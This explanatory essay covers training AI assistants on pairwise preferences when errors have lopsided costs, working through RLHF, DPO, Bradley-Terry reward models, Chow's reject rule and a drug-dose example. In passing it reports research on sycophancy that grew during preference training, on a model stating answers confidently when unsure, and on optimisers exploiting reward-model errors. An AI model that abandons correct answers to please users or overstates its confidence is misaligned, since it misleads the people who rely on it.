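# Training AI assistants on pairwise preferences when some mistakes cost far more than others

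## What are lopsided error costs, and how are assistants trained on comparisons?

Error costs are lopsided, or asymmetric, when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant what dose of a drug to take. A correct answer is worth +1, since it saves the user a phone call or a wait. Declining to answer is worth 0. A wrong answer is worth −99, since the user may act on it. Now take an assistant that always answers such questions and is right 95% of the time. Its average payoff per question is

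$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-99) = 0.95 - 4.95 = -4.0$$

If a good answer scores 1 point more than declining and a bad answer scores 99 points less, an assistant that gives 950 good answers and 50 bad ones ends 4,000 points below one that declines every time. With these scores, answering is better than declining only when the assistant is more than 99% confident.

The numbers in the drug example are illustrative, but their form comes from research on why language models confidently state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test questions that award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake, where $t$ is the confidence the examiner asks for. Setting $t$ at 0.99 makes the penalty 99. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores short factual answers on a scale a hundred times smaller (0.01, 0 and −0.99 at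 the same setting). The incentives are identical because they depend only on the cost ratio, which is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a correct one, both measured relative to declining. In the drug example, the cost ratio is 99.

Developers commonly train assistants on comparisons, which record that one response beat another but not by how much. For an assistant to learn a cost ratio of 99 from this training, the comparisons must convey that ratio.

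### From comparisons to a reward model

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing, which does not by itself make it a useful assistant. The usual next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs behaviour that is hard to capture in a scoring rule, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving numerical scores, and about an hour of such feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

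Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT. Contractors first supplied demonstrations of good behaviour for about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Each row of the resulting data holds a prompt, the response the contractor preferred and the one they rejected.

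From these rows the developers fit a reward model. It is a copy of the language model with the output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and produces one number. To connect that number to the raters' choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

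Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ depends only on the reward gap, which is the reward for $y_1$ minus the reward for $y_2$. The probability is 50% when the gap is 0, about 73% when it is 1 and about 95% when it is 3. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' Elo points used to estimate who will win.

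Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 higher than the other, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so pairs can identify only the gaps between rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out.

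### From the reward model to the assistant

The last step is reinforcement learning proper. The assistant writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

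Here $\pi$ is the assistant being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses typical of the starting model. Its scores are unreliable for responses far from those, and an optimiser tends to find the ones it overrates.

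The method worked well enough to become standard. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on comparisons can therefore reduce confident errors, but it is unclear whether it reduces each error in proportion to its cost.

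The first term of the objective is an average of rewards. If the reward model scored the three outcomes of the drug question at 1, 0 and −99, maximising that average would already discourage reckless answering, apart from the effect of the drift penalty. This narrows down where a failure could come from, because the scores have to reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others, and the reward model learns those scores from the pairs.

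Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the objective above, which is that its exact solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best assistant is the starting model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the assistant: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the reward gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

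$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the pairs, without fitting a reward model or sampling responses during training. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the reinforcement learning it replaces. The change makes less difference for lopsided costs than one might hope, because DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry loss and the same rows of data.

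Current pipelines are more complicated than this sketch. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers in production usually repeat the steps, collecting more preferences and refitting. AI models also produce many of the pairs, which is a much bigger change than any in the format of the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, treats DPO as a way of learning from the contrast between a stronger and a weaker response. For one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, count 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred response and a small one the rejected response, and another 125,000 that relied on GPT-4.1 as judge. A final stage of reinforcement learning then uses tasks with checkable answers. People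 are still involved, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

### What makes the data symmetric

Preference data are symmetric in that swapping the two responses only flips the label. Neither position in the pair is reserved for the dangerous response. "A beat B" and "B lost to A" are the same fact, and since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, they produce the same loss.

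The symmetry extends across prompts, because each comparison counts once regardless of its subject. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of responses. In one, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly every rater would prefer the better response in both pairs, and each choice enters the data as one win. The loss also treats the pairs alike. During training, a pair pushes on the reward gap with strength $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which depends on how badly the reward model currently predicts the label. While the gap is still zero, the push is one half for both pairs.

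When standard training does weight comparisons, it does so for reasons other than the cost of mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the comparisons within each prompt so that a prompt with nine ranked responses would not outweigh one with four. Even when raters state how strongly they prefer a response, that information may be discarded. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work in which raters used an eight-point scale and the developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss.

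Economists distinguish ordinal information, which gives only the order of outcomes, from cardinal information, which also gives the relative size of the differences. Comparison labels leave out those sizes. If the payoff of a wrong answer to the drug question changes from −99 to −1, the order stays the same: correct beats declining, and declining beats wrong. A rater who follows that order produces exactly the same labels in both cases. Yet the assistant that is right 95% of the time now averages 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90 per answer, so it should answer when the payoff is −1 and decline when it is −99. The Bradley-Terry model does infer sizes from how often raters agree, but they are agreeing about which response is better, not about how much is at stake.

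None of this depends on raters making mistakes, but it is easy to confuse with two problems that do involve flawed labels. One is label noise, the random variation that arises when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or two sensible people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Collecting more labels averages out much of this noise.

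Rater bias is a consistent preference, and more labels from the same raters only reinforce it. Lambert's examples include preferences for long answers, for certain formatting and for responses that agree with the user. Bias can also enter the data without human raters. Blank and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. For the Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the researchers found no overt examples of this behavior in the training pairs. The rate was 35% when they trained only on the pairs written by a large and a small model, and 0.6% when they reversed the labels on those pairs. In the drug example, an assistant with this bias would give the right dose and then abandon it because the user objects.

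Serious and minor mistakes can get equal weight even when the labels contain no noise or bias. A pharmacist who never misclicks and has no favourite style would prefer a response without a typo in one comparison and a response with the correct dose in another. Each preference adds one row to the dataset, and the two rows count equally, although a wrong dose can do far more harm than a typo.

### Calibration and abstention

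Whether an assistant should answer the drug question depends on how likely it is to be right, so its confidence needs to be calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability.

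Calibration alone does not help the assistant much. If it gives 95% confidence on every drug question and is right on 95% of them, it is perfectly calibrated but should never answer. Now suppose it can sort a thousand questions into 900 on which it is 99.9% reliable and 100 on which it is right about half the time. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. If it answers only the 900, it can expect about 899 correct answers and 0.9 wrong ones, for a total of +810, compared with −4,000 for answering everything.

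Some evidence suggests that training after the pretraining stage worsens calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than its predecessor but makes slightly more false factual claims, and that it sometimes stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. Accuracy and false claims can both increase if the newer model answers questions that the older one would have left unanswered. At a cost ratio of 99, answering those extra questions usually does more harm than good.

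Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by referring the user to someone else. Experiments need a precise criterion, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts only the exact reply "IDK". In conversation, abstention can take other forms, such as "Ask your pharmacist", but a reply that gives a specific dose and then adds "but ask your pharmacist" is a hedged answer. The payoff of 0 for abstaining is only a reference point, since a patient who gets no answer may also come to harm.

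Training on comparisons provides little information about abstention unless one of the two responses abstains. Lambert stresses that the preferred response only has to be better than the other one shown, and may still be wrong. If both responses give a wrong dose, the rater picks the less harmful one, and training raises its score relative to the other. The label doesn't show whether declining to answer would have been better than both.

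Developers can account for a cost ratio of 99 at three points. They can put the costs into the preference data, for instance by asking raters how much they would pay for the better response, as Whitfill and Slocum did. They can change the reinforcement learning objective, either by adding an explicit penalty for wrong answers or by replacing the average reward with another measure, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction of outcomes. Or they can leave training unchanged and, at deployment, show users only answers whose estimated chance of being correct exceeds a threshold.

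## What does the theory of asymmetric loss say the best response is?

To judge whether training on comparisons falls short, we need to know how an assistant would respond if it fully accounted for how serious each mistake is. Statisticians and economists worked out the best response for forecasters, property valuers and machines that read printed characters long before language models existed. Their results apply to a drug question in two ways, because the assistant may have to estimate a number and may also have to decide whether to answer at all.

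### Estimating a number

Forecasters commonly penalise the square of the error, so an estimate 10 units too high is penalised as much as one 10 units too low. The best estimate is then the mean of the possible values. The economist Clive Granger objected in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001) that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. Granger suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, and called this useful but suboptimal. Under fairly general conditions, the constant can be zero if the costs are symmetric. If costs rise linearly with the size of the error, but more steeply in one direction, a simple expression gives the constant.

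Suppose an assistant has to estimate the right dose for a patient. The evidence points to 50 mg, and the uncertainty around that figure follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mg. Each milligram too much does 99 times as much harm as each milligram too little. Now consider raising the estimate $d$ by a tiny amount. If the right dose is below $d$, this costs 99 per milligram, and if the right dose is above $d$, it saves 1 per milligram. Let $F(d)$ be the probability that the right dose is below $d$. At the best estimate the two effects balance:

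$$99\,F(d) = 1 - F(d) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(d) = \frac{1}{100}$$

So the best estimate is the 1st percentile of the distribution, which for a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at 38.4 mg. In general, if the loss is $c_u$ for each unit the estimate is too low and $c_o$ for each unit it is too high, the best estimate is the quantile $d$ at which $F(d) = c_u/(c_u + c_o)$. When the two losses are equal, this is the median. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) points out that the rule holds for any distribution. By its formulas, ignoring the asymmetry in the dose example raises the expected loss from about 13 at 38.4 mg to about 199 at 50 mg.

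A straight line may understate the danger of large overdoses. In a 1975 study of real estate assessment, Hal Varian introduced a loss that rises roughly exponentially on one side and roughly linearly on the other, hence its name, LINEX. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, writes it as

$$L(\Delta) = b\,\big(e^{a\Delta} - a\Delta - 1\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimate minus the true value, $b$ sets the scale and $a$ sets the asymmetry. When $a$ is positive, estimates that are too high are the costly ones. If the true value is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss of an estimate $d$ is

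$$b\,\big(e^{a(d-\mu) + a^2\sigma^2/2} - a(d-\mu) - 1\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero makes the exponent zero, so the best estimate is $d = \mu - a\sigma^2/2$.

With $a = 0.63$ per milligram, an estimate 10 mg too high produces roughly 100 times the loss of one 10 mg too low. The best estimate is 50 − 0.63 × 25/2, or about 42.1 mg. This is less cautious than the 38.4 mg from the linear loss because the LINEX ratio depends on the size of the error, and is about 9 to 1 for errors of 5 mg and more than 25,000 to 1 for errors of 20 mg.

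| Loss | Best estimate, standard deviation 5 mg | Best estimate, standard deviation 10 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 50 mg | 50 mg |
| Linear, 99 to 1 | 38.4 mg | 26.7 mg |
| LINEX, $a = 0.63$ | 42.1 mg | 18.5 mg |

Doubling the standard deviation doubles the reduction under the linear loss and quadruples it under LINEX. The ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error has a weaker effect. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, give the linear adjustment as 1.34 standard deviations at 10 to 1 and 2.33 at 100 to 1, so a tenfold increase in the ratio less than doubles the adjustment.

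### Why a fixed margin of caution fails

Granger's constant is exactly right only if every case is equally uncertain. Christoffersen and Diebold drop that assumption and compare three forecasts, which are the mean, the mean minus a constant suited to average uncertainty, and the mean adjusted for the uncertainty of each case. The third does best by construction. The constant can do worse than no adjustment when uncertainty is low.

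In the dose example, a fixed margin can be too large or too small. Suppose the assistant always subtracts the amount that is optimal for a standard deviation of 5 mg. Under the LINEX loss, that margin is 7.9 mg. For a patient whose right dose is known to within a standard deviation of 2 mg, the optimum is only 1.3 mg, and subtracting 7.9 mg produces more than three times the expected loss of subtracting nothing. Under the linear loss, the fixed margin is 11.6 mg, which leaves a patient with a standard deviation of 10 mg with a 12% chance of an overdose instead of the intended 1%.

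A best guess of 50 mg is therefore not enough to choose a dose. Granger (1999) concluded in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that forecasts based on the mean are optimal only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters generally need to supply the whole predictive distribution.

Asymmetric loss also makes a record of errors harder to interpret. Forecasters who follow these rules will err in one direction on average, and Zellner argued that economists were wrong to treat such a bias as evidence of irrationality. A review of professional forecasts found that almost all forecasters underestimated inflation and most overestimated real growth. Zellner noted that this pattern could come from an unusual period, irrationality or a sensible response to asymmetric loss, and that the errors alone could not show which. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose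 dose estimates run low may be working as intended.

### Answering or declining

The theory of declining to answer began with machines that read text. Worn or smudged printing makes some characters ambiguous, and a machine can reject a character instead of guessing. Chow treated this as minimising expected loss, with the loss for each outcome set in advance, in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957). Chow later worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The resulting policy, known as Chow's rule, is to answer only when the expected loss of the best answer is below the loss of declining. If an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and declining has a loss of $c$, this means answering when the probability of being correct exceeds $1 - c$.

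In the drug example a correct answer is worth +1, declining 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, where $L$ is the cost ratio. If the assistant's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering is better than declining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

At $L = 99$ the threshold is 99%. Chow's rule gives the same result. Measured from the best outcome, declining loses 1 and a wrong answer loses $1 + L$, so $c = 1/(1+L)$ on Chow's scale. As with the dose estimate, when the loss from one error is 99 times the loss from the other, the best policy accepts a 1% chance of the worse error.

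In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives a general form for such decisions, using a table of the cost of each action in each state of the world. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, leaves the best decisions unchanged. With two actions and two states, the costs affect the decision only through a probability threshold. The test instructions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) illustrate this. One version gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a mistake, while another gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Both make answering worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above 75%. The arithmetic is easy to get wrong, and the paper corrects an earlier preprint that gave a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, although that penalty implies a threshold of 67%.

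So far declining has cost nothing beyond the lost benefit of a correct answer. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a test of language models with a separate error cost for each question, add a cost $C$ for refusing a question that the assistant had enough information to answer. The user may still need the information and have to seek it elsewhere. Declining is now worth $-C$, so the assistant should answer when

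$$p - (1-p)L > -C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

The table shows the thresholds for refusal costs of 0, 2 and 9. Lei and colleagues use 2 in their main results.

| Loss from a wrong answer, $L$ | Threshold, $C = 0$ | Threshold, $C = 2$ | Threshold, $C = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | always answer | always answer |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | always answer |
| 99 | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

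A penalty of 2 for refusing triples the acceptable chance of error, from 1% to 3%, even though it is small beside the loss of 99 for a wrong answer. Relative to refusing, a correct answer now gains 3 instead of 1 and a wrong answer loses 97 instead of 99, so the ratio of loss to gain falls from 99 to about 32.

Since small penalties for refusing matter this much, they should not be counted twice. Elkan gives an example from a widely used dataset on bank loans, whose cost table charges 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one. The bank's cash position is the same after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal. The table counts a forgone profit as a cost but does not measure the other outcomes from the same baseline. In the drug example, the comparison already includes the +1 that the user misses when the assistant declines, so $C$ should cover only further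 harm, such as a delay in treatment. It should also apply whether or not the withheld answer would have been correct, because the patient who gets no answer is in the same position either way. Applying $C$ only when the withheld answer would have been correct changes the threshold to $L/(1+L+C)$. With $L = 99$ and $C = 50$, the threshold becomes 66% instead of 49%.

### A cost and a probability for each case

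Both inputs to the threshold rule can change from one question to the next. Elkan illustrates this for costs with a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains 20 dollars. The bank should therefore approve a 20-dollar payment if it is more than 66% likely to be legitimate, but a 1,000-dollar payment only if it is more than 96% likely. If each payment is 90% likely to be legitimate, the bank should approve the small one and refuse the large one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also states Chow's rule with a cost of declining that depends on the case. Costs vary in the same way for an assistant that answers questions about both vitamins and opioids.

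The probability has to be specific to the case too. Of the thousand drug questions from earlier, 900 were easy and 100 hard, and declining only the hard ones scored +810. An assistant that declines 100 at random answers the other 900 with 95% accuracy and scores −3,600. Both assistants refuse equally often, so a higher refusal rate alone is not evidence of better judgement.

Chow's rule assumes that the probability is exact. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as all real systems must. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same criticism and favours setting the thresholds from measured error rates. Elkan had already suggested a partial fix for simple classifiers that give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases in roughly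 the right order. A developer can find by experiment which stated probability corresponds to the desired threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a score which ranks cases correctly by expected cost is enough to build the best policy, provided that the cutoff is set properly. The developer still has to obtain such a score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that its own scoring rule, which rewards a model for answering above the threshold, does not ensure that the model knows its probability of being right, and that whether today's models follow such a threshold has to be tested.

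The theory also does not settle when to apply the costs. Elkan recommended training a classifier as usual and using the costs only in the final decision. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, finds that this approach is better under some conditions and that building the costs into training is better under others.

### What if nobody knows the costs?

The main objection to this approach is that real costs are rarely known as numbers. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of declining is hard to state when its units differ from those of the cost of an error, as with a patient's wait and a patient's injury. Even though both errors in Cain and Janssen's case were about money, they needed detailed discussions with a real estate agent to estimate the costs of valuing a house too high or too low. The agent's answers implied that overvaluing was about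 1.5 times as costly as undervaluing by the same amount. Their price model's typical error was about $8,500, so the linear loss implies quoting about $2,100 below the mean, while the LINEX loss fitted to the same agent's views implies quoting only about $770 below it. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) reviews how researchers have chosen the LINEX parameter, including by expert judgement and by trying a range of values, and finds that none of these methods gives much guidance for a new application.

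Choosing between answering and declining is less demanding because it depends on a single threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives the expected payoff lost through a wrong decision as $1 + L$ times the distance between the probability and the correct threshold. If the true $L$ is 99, a wrong decision loses 1 point for each percentage point of distance. A developer who assumes a different value, $L'$, makes wrong decisions only when the probability falls between the two thresholds, and loses at most $|L - L'|/(1+L')$ in expected payoff on any question.

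| Assumed $L'$, when the true $L$ is 99 | Threshold used | Largest expected loss on one question |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 49 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Misjudging the ratio $L$ by a factor of two in either direction loses at most 1 point per question, about what a correct answer is worth. Larger errors do more damage when the assumed ratio is too low. A ratio ten times too low can lose 9 points, whereas one that is too high can never lose more than the missed benefit of answering, which is 1 point here and $1 + C$ when refusals also carry a penalty. Overconfidence can do more damage than a moderate error in $L$. An assistant that reports 99.5% confidence but is right 95% of the time loses 4 points on average for every question it answers.

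A developer who is uncertain about $L$, the harm of a wrong answer, can put its average into the formula, because the expected payoff depends on $L$ only through that average. If the harm is equally likely to be 9 or 999, the average is 504 and the threshold is 99.8%. The severe possibility accounts for most of that average, so a developer who uses the typical harm instead will usually set the threshold too low.

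Another option is to set a target instead of stating a cost, such as answering as many questions as possible while keeping errors below 1% of the answers given. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy is still to answer when the expected cost is below a threshold, with random choices at the boundary if necessary. But the threshold may be very different. In the thousand drug questions, answering the 900 easy ones produces an error rate of only 0.1%, so the assistant can also answer 16 of the questions it gets right half the time and stay under the target. At a cost ratio of 99, each of those 16 loses 49 points on average, and together they reduce the total from +810 to +26.

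## Can a reward model learned from comparisons represent a 100-to-1 cost?

A reward model can represent a 100-to-1 cost, but it is unlikely to learn one from ordinary comparisons. It outputs a single number with no upper or lower limit, so it can score a correct dose at 1, declining at 0 and a wrong dose at −99. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all assistants identically if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that may differ from prompt to prompt. The reward model therefore only has to get the ratio of the gaps between scores right.

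Whether the labels determine the cost ratio is a harder question, which statisticians call identification. A reward function is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that when several functions fit the data equally well, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour. Here the ambiguity matters, because the cost ratio determines whether the assistant should answer at all.

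### What a ranking leaves open

Raters who never make a mistake produce the same labels at every positive cost ratio. Their labels are therefore consistent with every confidence threshold between 0 and 100%, and collecting more such labels would not rule out any threshold.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use the same point in a proof in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability, where a loss is worth −10. Raters who compare outcomes rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, however large the win is. But the risky action is better only if the win is worth more than 10. If the win is really worth 11, a reward model can learn a value of 9 and still fit an unlimited number of labels perfectly, but the safe action will then wrongly score higher.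 An assistant asked for a dose faces the same choice because it doesn't know whether its answer is right. Answering is the risky action, and declining is the safe one.

Skalse and colleagues worked out which aspects of a reward function remain ambiguous after learning from many kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and several forms of comparison. For most kinds, the ambiguity does not affect which policy is best in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of outcomes, which is not enough to identify the best policy when outcomes are uncertain.

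### What choice frequencies add

Real raters disagree with one another and with themselves, and the Bradley-Terry model turns this disagreement into a measurement. If raters choose one response with probability $p$, the model implies a reward gap of

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one gap in reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if raters see everything relevant and choose as the formula assumes, their choice probabilities determine all the rewards up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Under these conditions, noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones.

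A reward model learned from comparisons can represent a 100-to-1 cost in principle, but in practice the win rates saturate. A reward gap of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, and a gap only five times as large gives 99.3%, which is already close to the ceiling. The table shows what raters would have to do for one gap to be 99 times the other.

| Gap, correct over declining | Raters choose the correct dose | Gap, declining over wrong | Raters choose the wrong dose |
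|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.99 | 27 times in 100 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 9.9 | once in 20,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 99 | once in $10^{43}$ |

In the middle row, raters choose almost at random between a correct dose and a refusal, yet almost never choose the wrong dose over a refusal. Even if people behaved this way, confirming it would take a great many labels. In 20,000 comparisons of a refusal with the wrong dose, there is a 37% chance that raters never choose the wrong dose. Measuring the gap of 0.1 between the correct dose and a refusal, with a standard error of 10% of the gap, takes another 40,000 comparisons. In the top row, the large gap is easy to measure, but measuring the small one with the same relative precision takes about 4 million comparisons.

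Careless raters make this worse. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even the most obvious choice wins only 95% of comparisons. A developer who ignored the carelessness would infer a reward gap of 2.9. Christiano and colleagues corrected for the random answers, which removes the bias but does not help distinguish a gap of 9.9 from a gap of 99, because the two win rates differ by less than one in 20,000.

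Measuring a large gap in small steps is one way to avoid saturation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses that are relatively close in reward, where the formula works better. If 99 steps, each with a gap of 1, led from declining down to giving the wrong dose, then 100 comparisons per step, or only 9,900 in all, would measure the total gap of 99 with a standard error of about 2. But it is hard to see what the 98 responses in between would be. Raters would have to prefer the worse response in each neighbouring pair 27% of the time, and the logistic formula would have to be accurate enough for the sum of the measured gaps to be reliable.

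Accuracy scores for reward models usually measure whether the model gets the order right, and data that are good for measuring gaps can be bad for learning that order. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, find that wide gaps make the order easier to learn. In one simulation, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ranks, which erases all information about the size of the gaps. The learned order became more accurate, especially when data were scarce. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons without representing the cost ratio at all.

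### When one side always wins

Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically compare each pair of responses only once, so they don't show how often one response would beat the other. Glickman (2026) explains in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* that if player A beats player B five times out of five, the maximum-likelihood estimate of A's win probability is 1, which implies an infinite gap between their scores. Finite estimates exist only if every group of competitors has both beaten and lost to someone outside the group. A response with the correct dose that never loses, or one with a wrong dose that never wins, violates this condition.

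Developers keep the gap finite by regularizing, which means adding a penalty or artificial data that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Glickman's version credits each side with a small number $\delta$ of imaginary wins. If an analyst thinks one win should imply a 99% chance of winning again, $\delta$ is 1/98. For a pair considered on its own, the gap after $n$ wins and no losses is then $\log(98n + 1)$, or 4.6 after one win, 6.2 after five and 9.2 after a hundred. The same response would have to win more than $10^{195}$ times for the gap to reach 99 times its value after one win. If the analyst chose 90% instead, the gap after one win would be 2.2. With either choice, the gap is the same whether the losing response's mistake is a typo or a dangerous dose.

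Suppose raters compare each pair of responses to the drug question (correct, wrong and declining) 1,000 times and always choose the better one. Declining then wins against the wrong dose as often as it loses to the correct one, so a regularizer that treats wins and losses alike will place its reward exactly halfway between the other two. The estimated cost ratio is then 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, whatever the true harm. An assistant following these rewards would answer whenever it was 95% confident, and lose 4 points on average each time.

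Neural reward models do not learn a separate score for each response. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that if all the labels for a pair favour the same response, training could in theory still push the gap between the two scores towards infinity, but that a network gives similar responses similar scores, which helps keep the gap finite. This is not always enough. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities drifting to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a loss term that restrains the gap.

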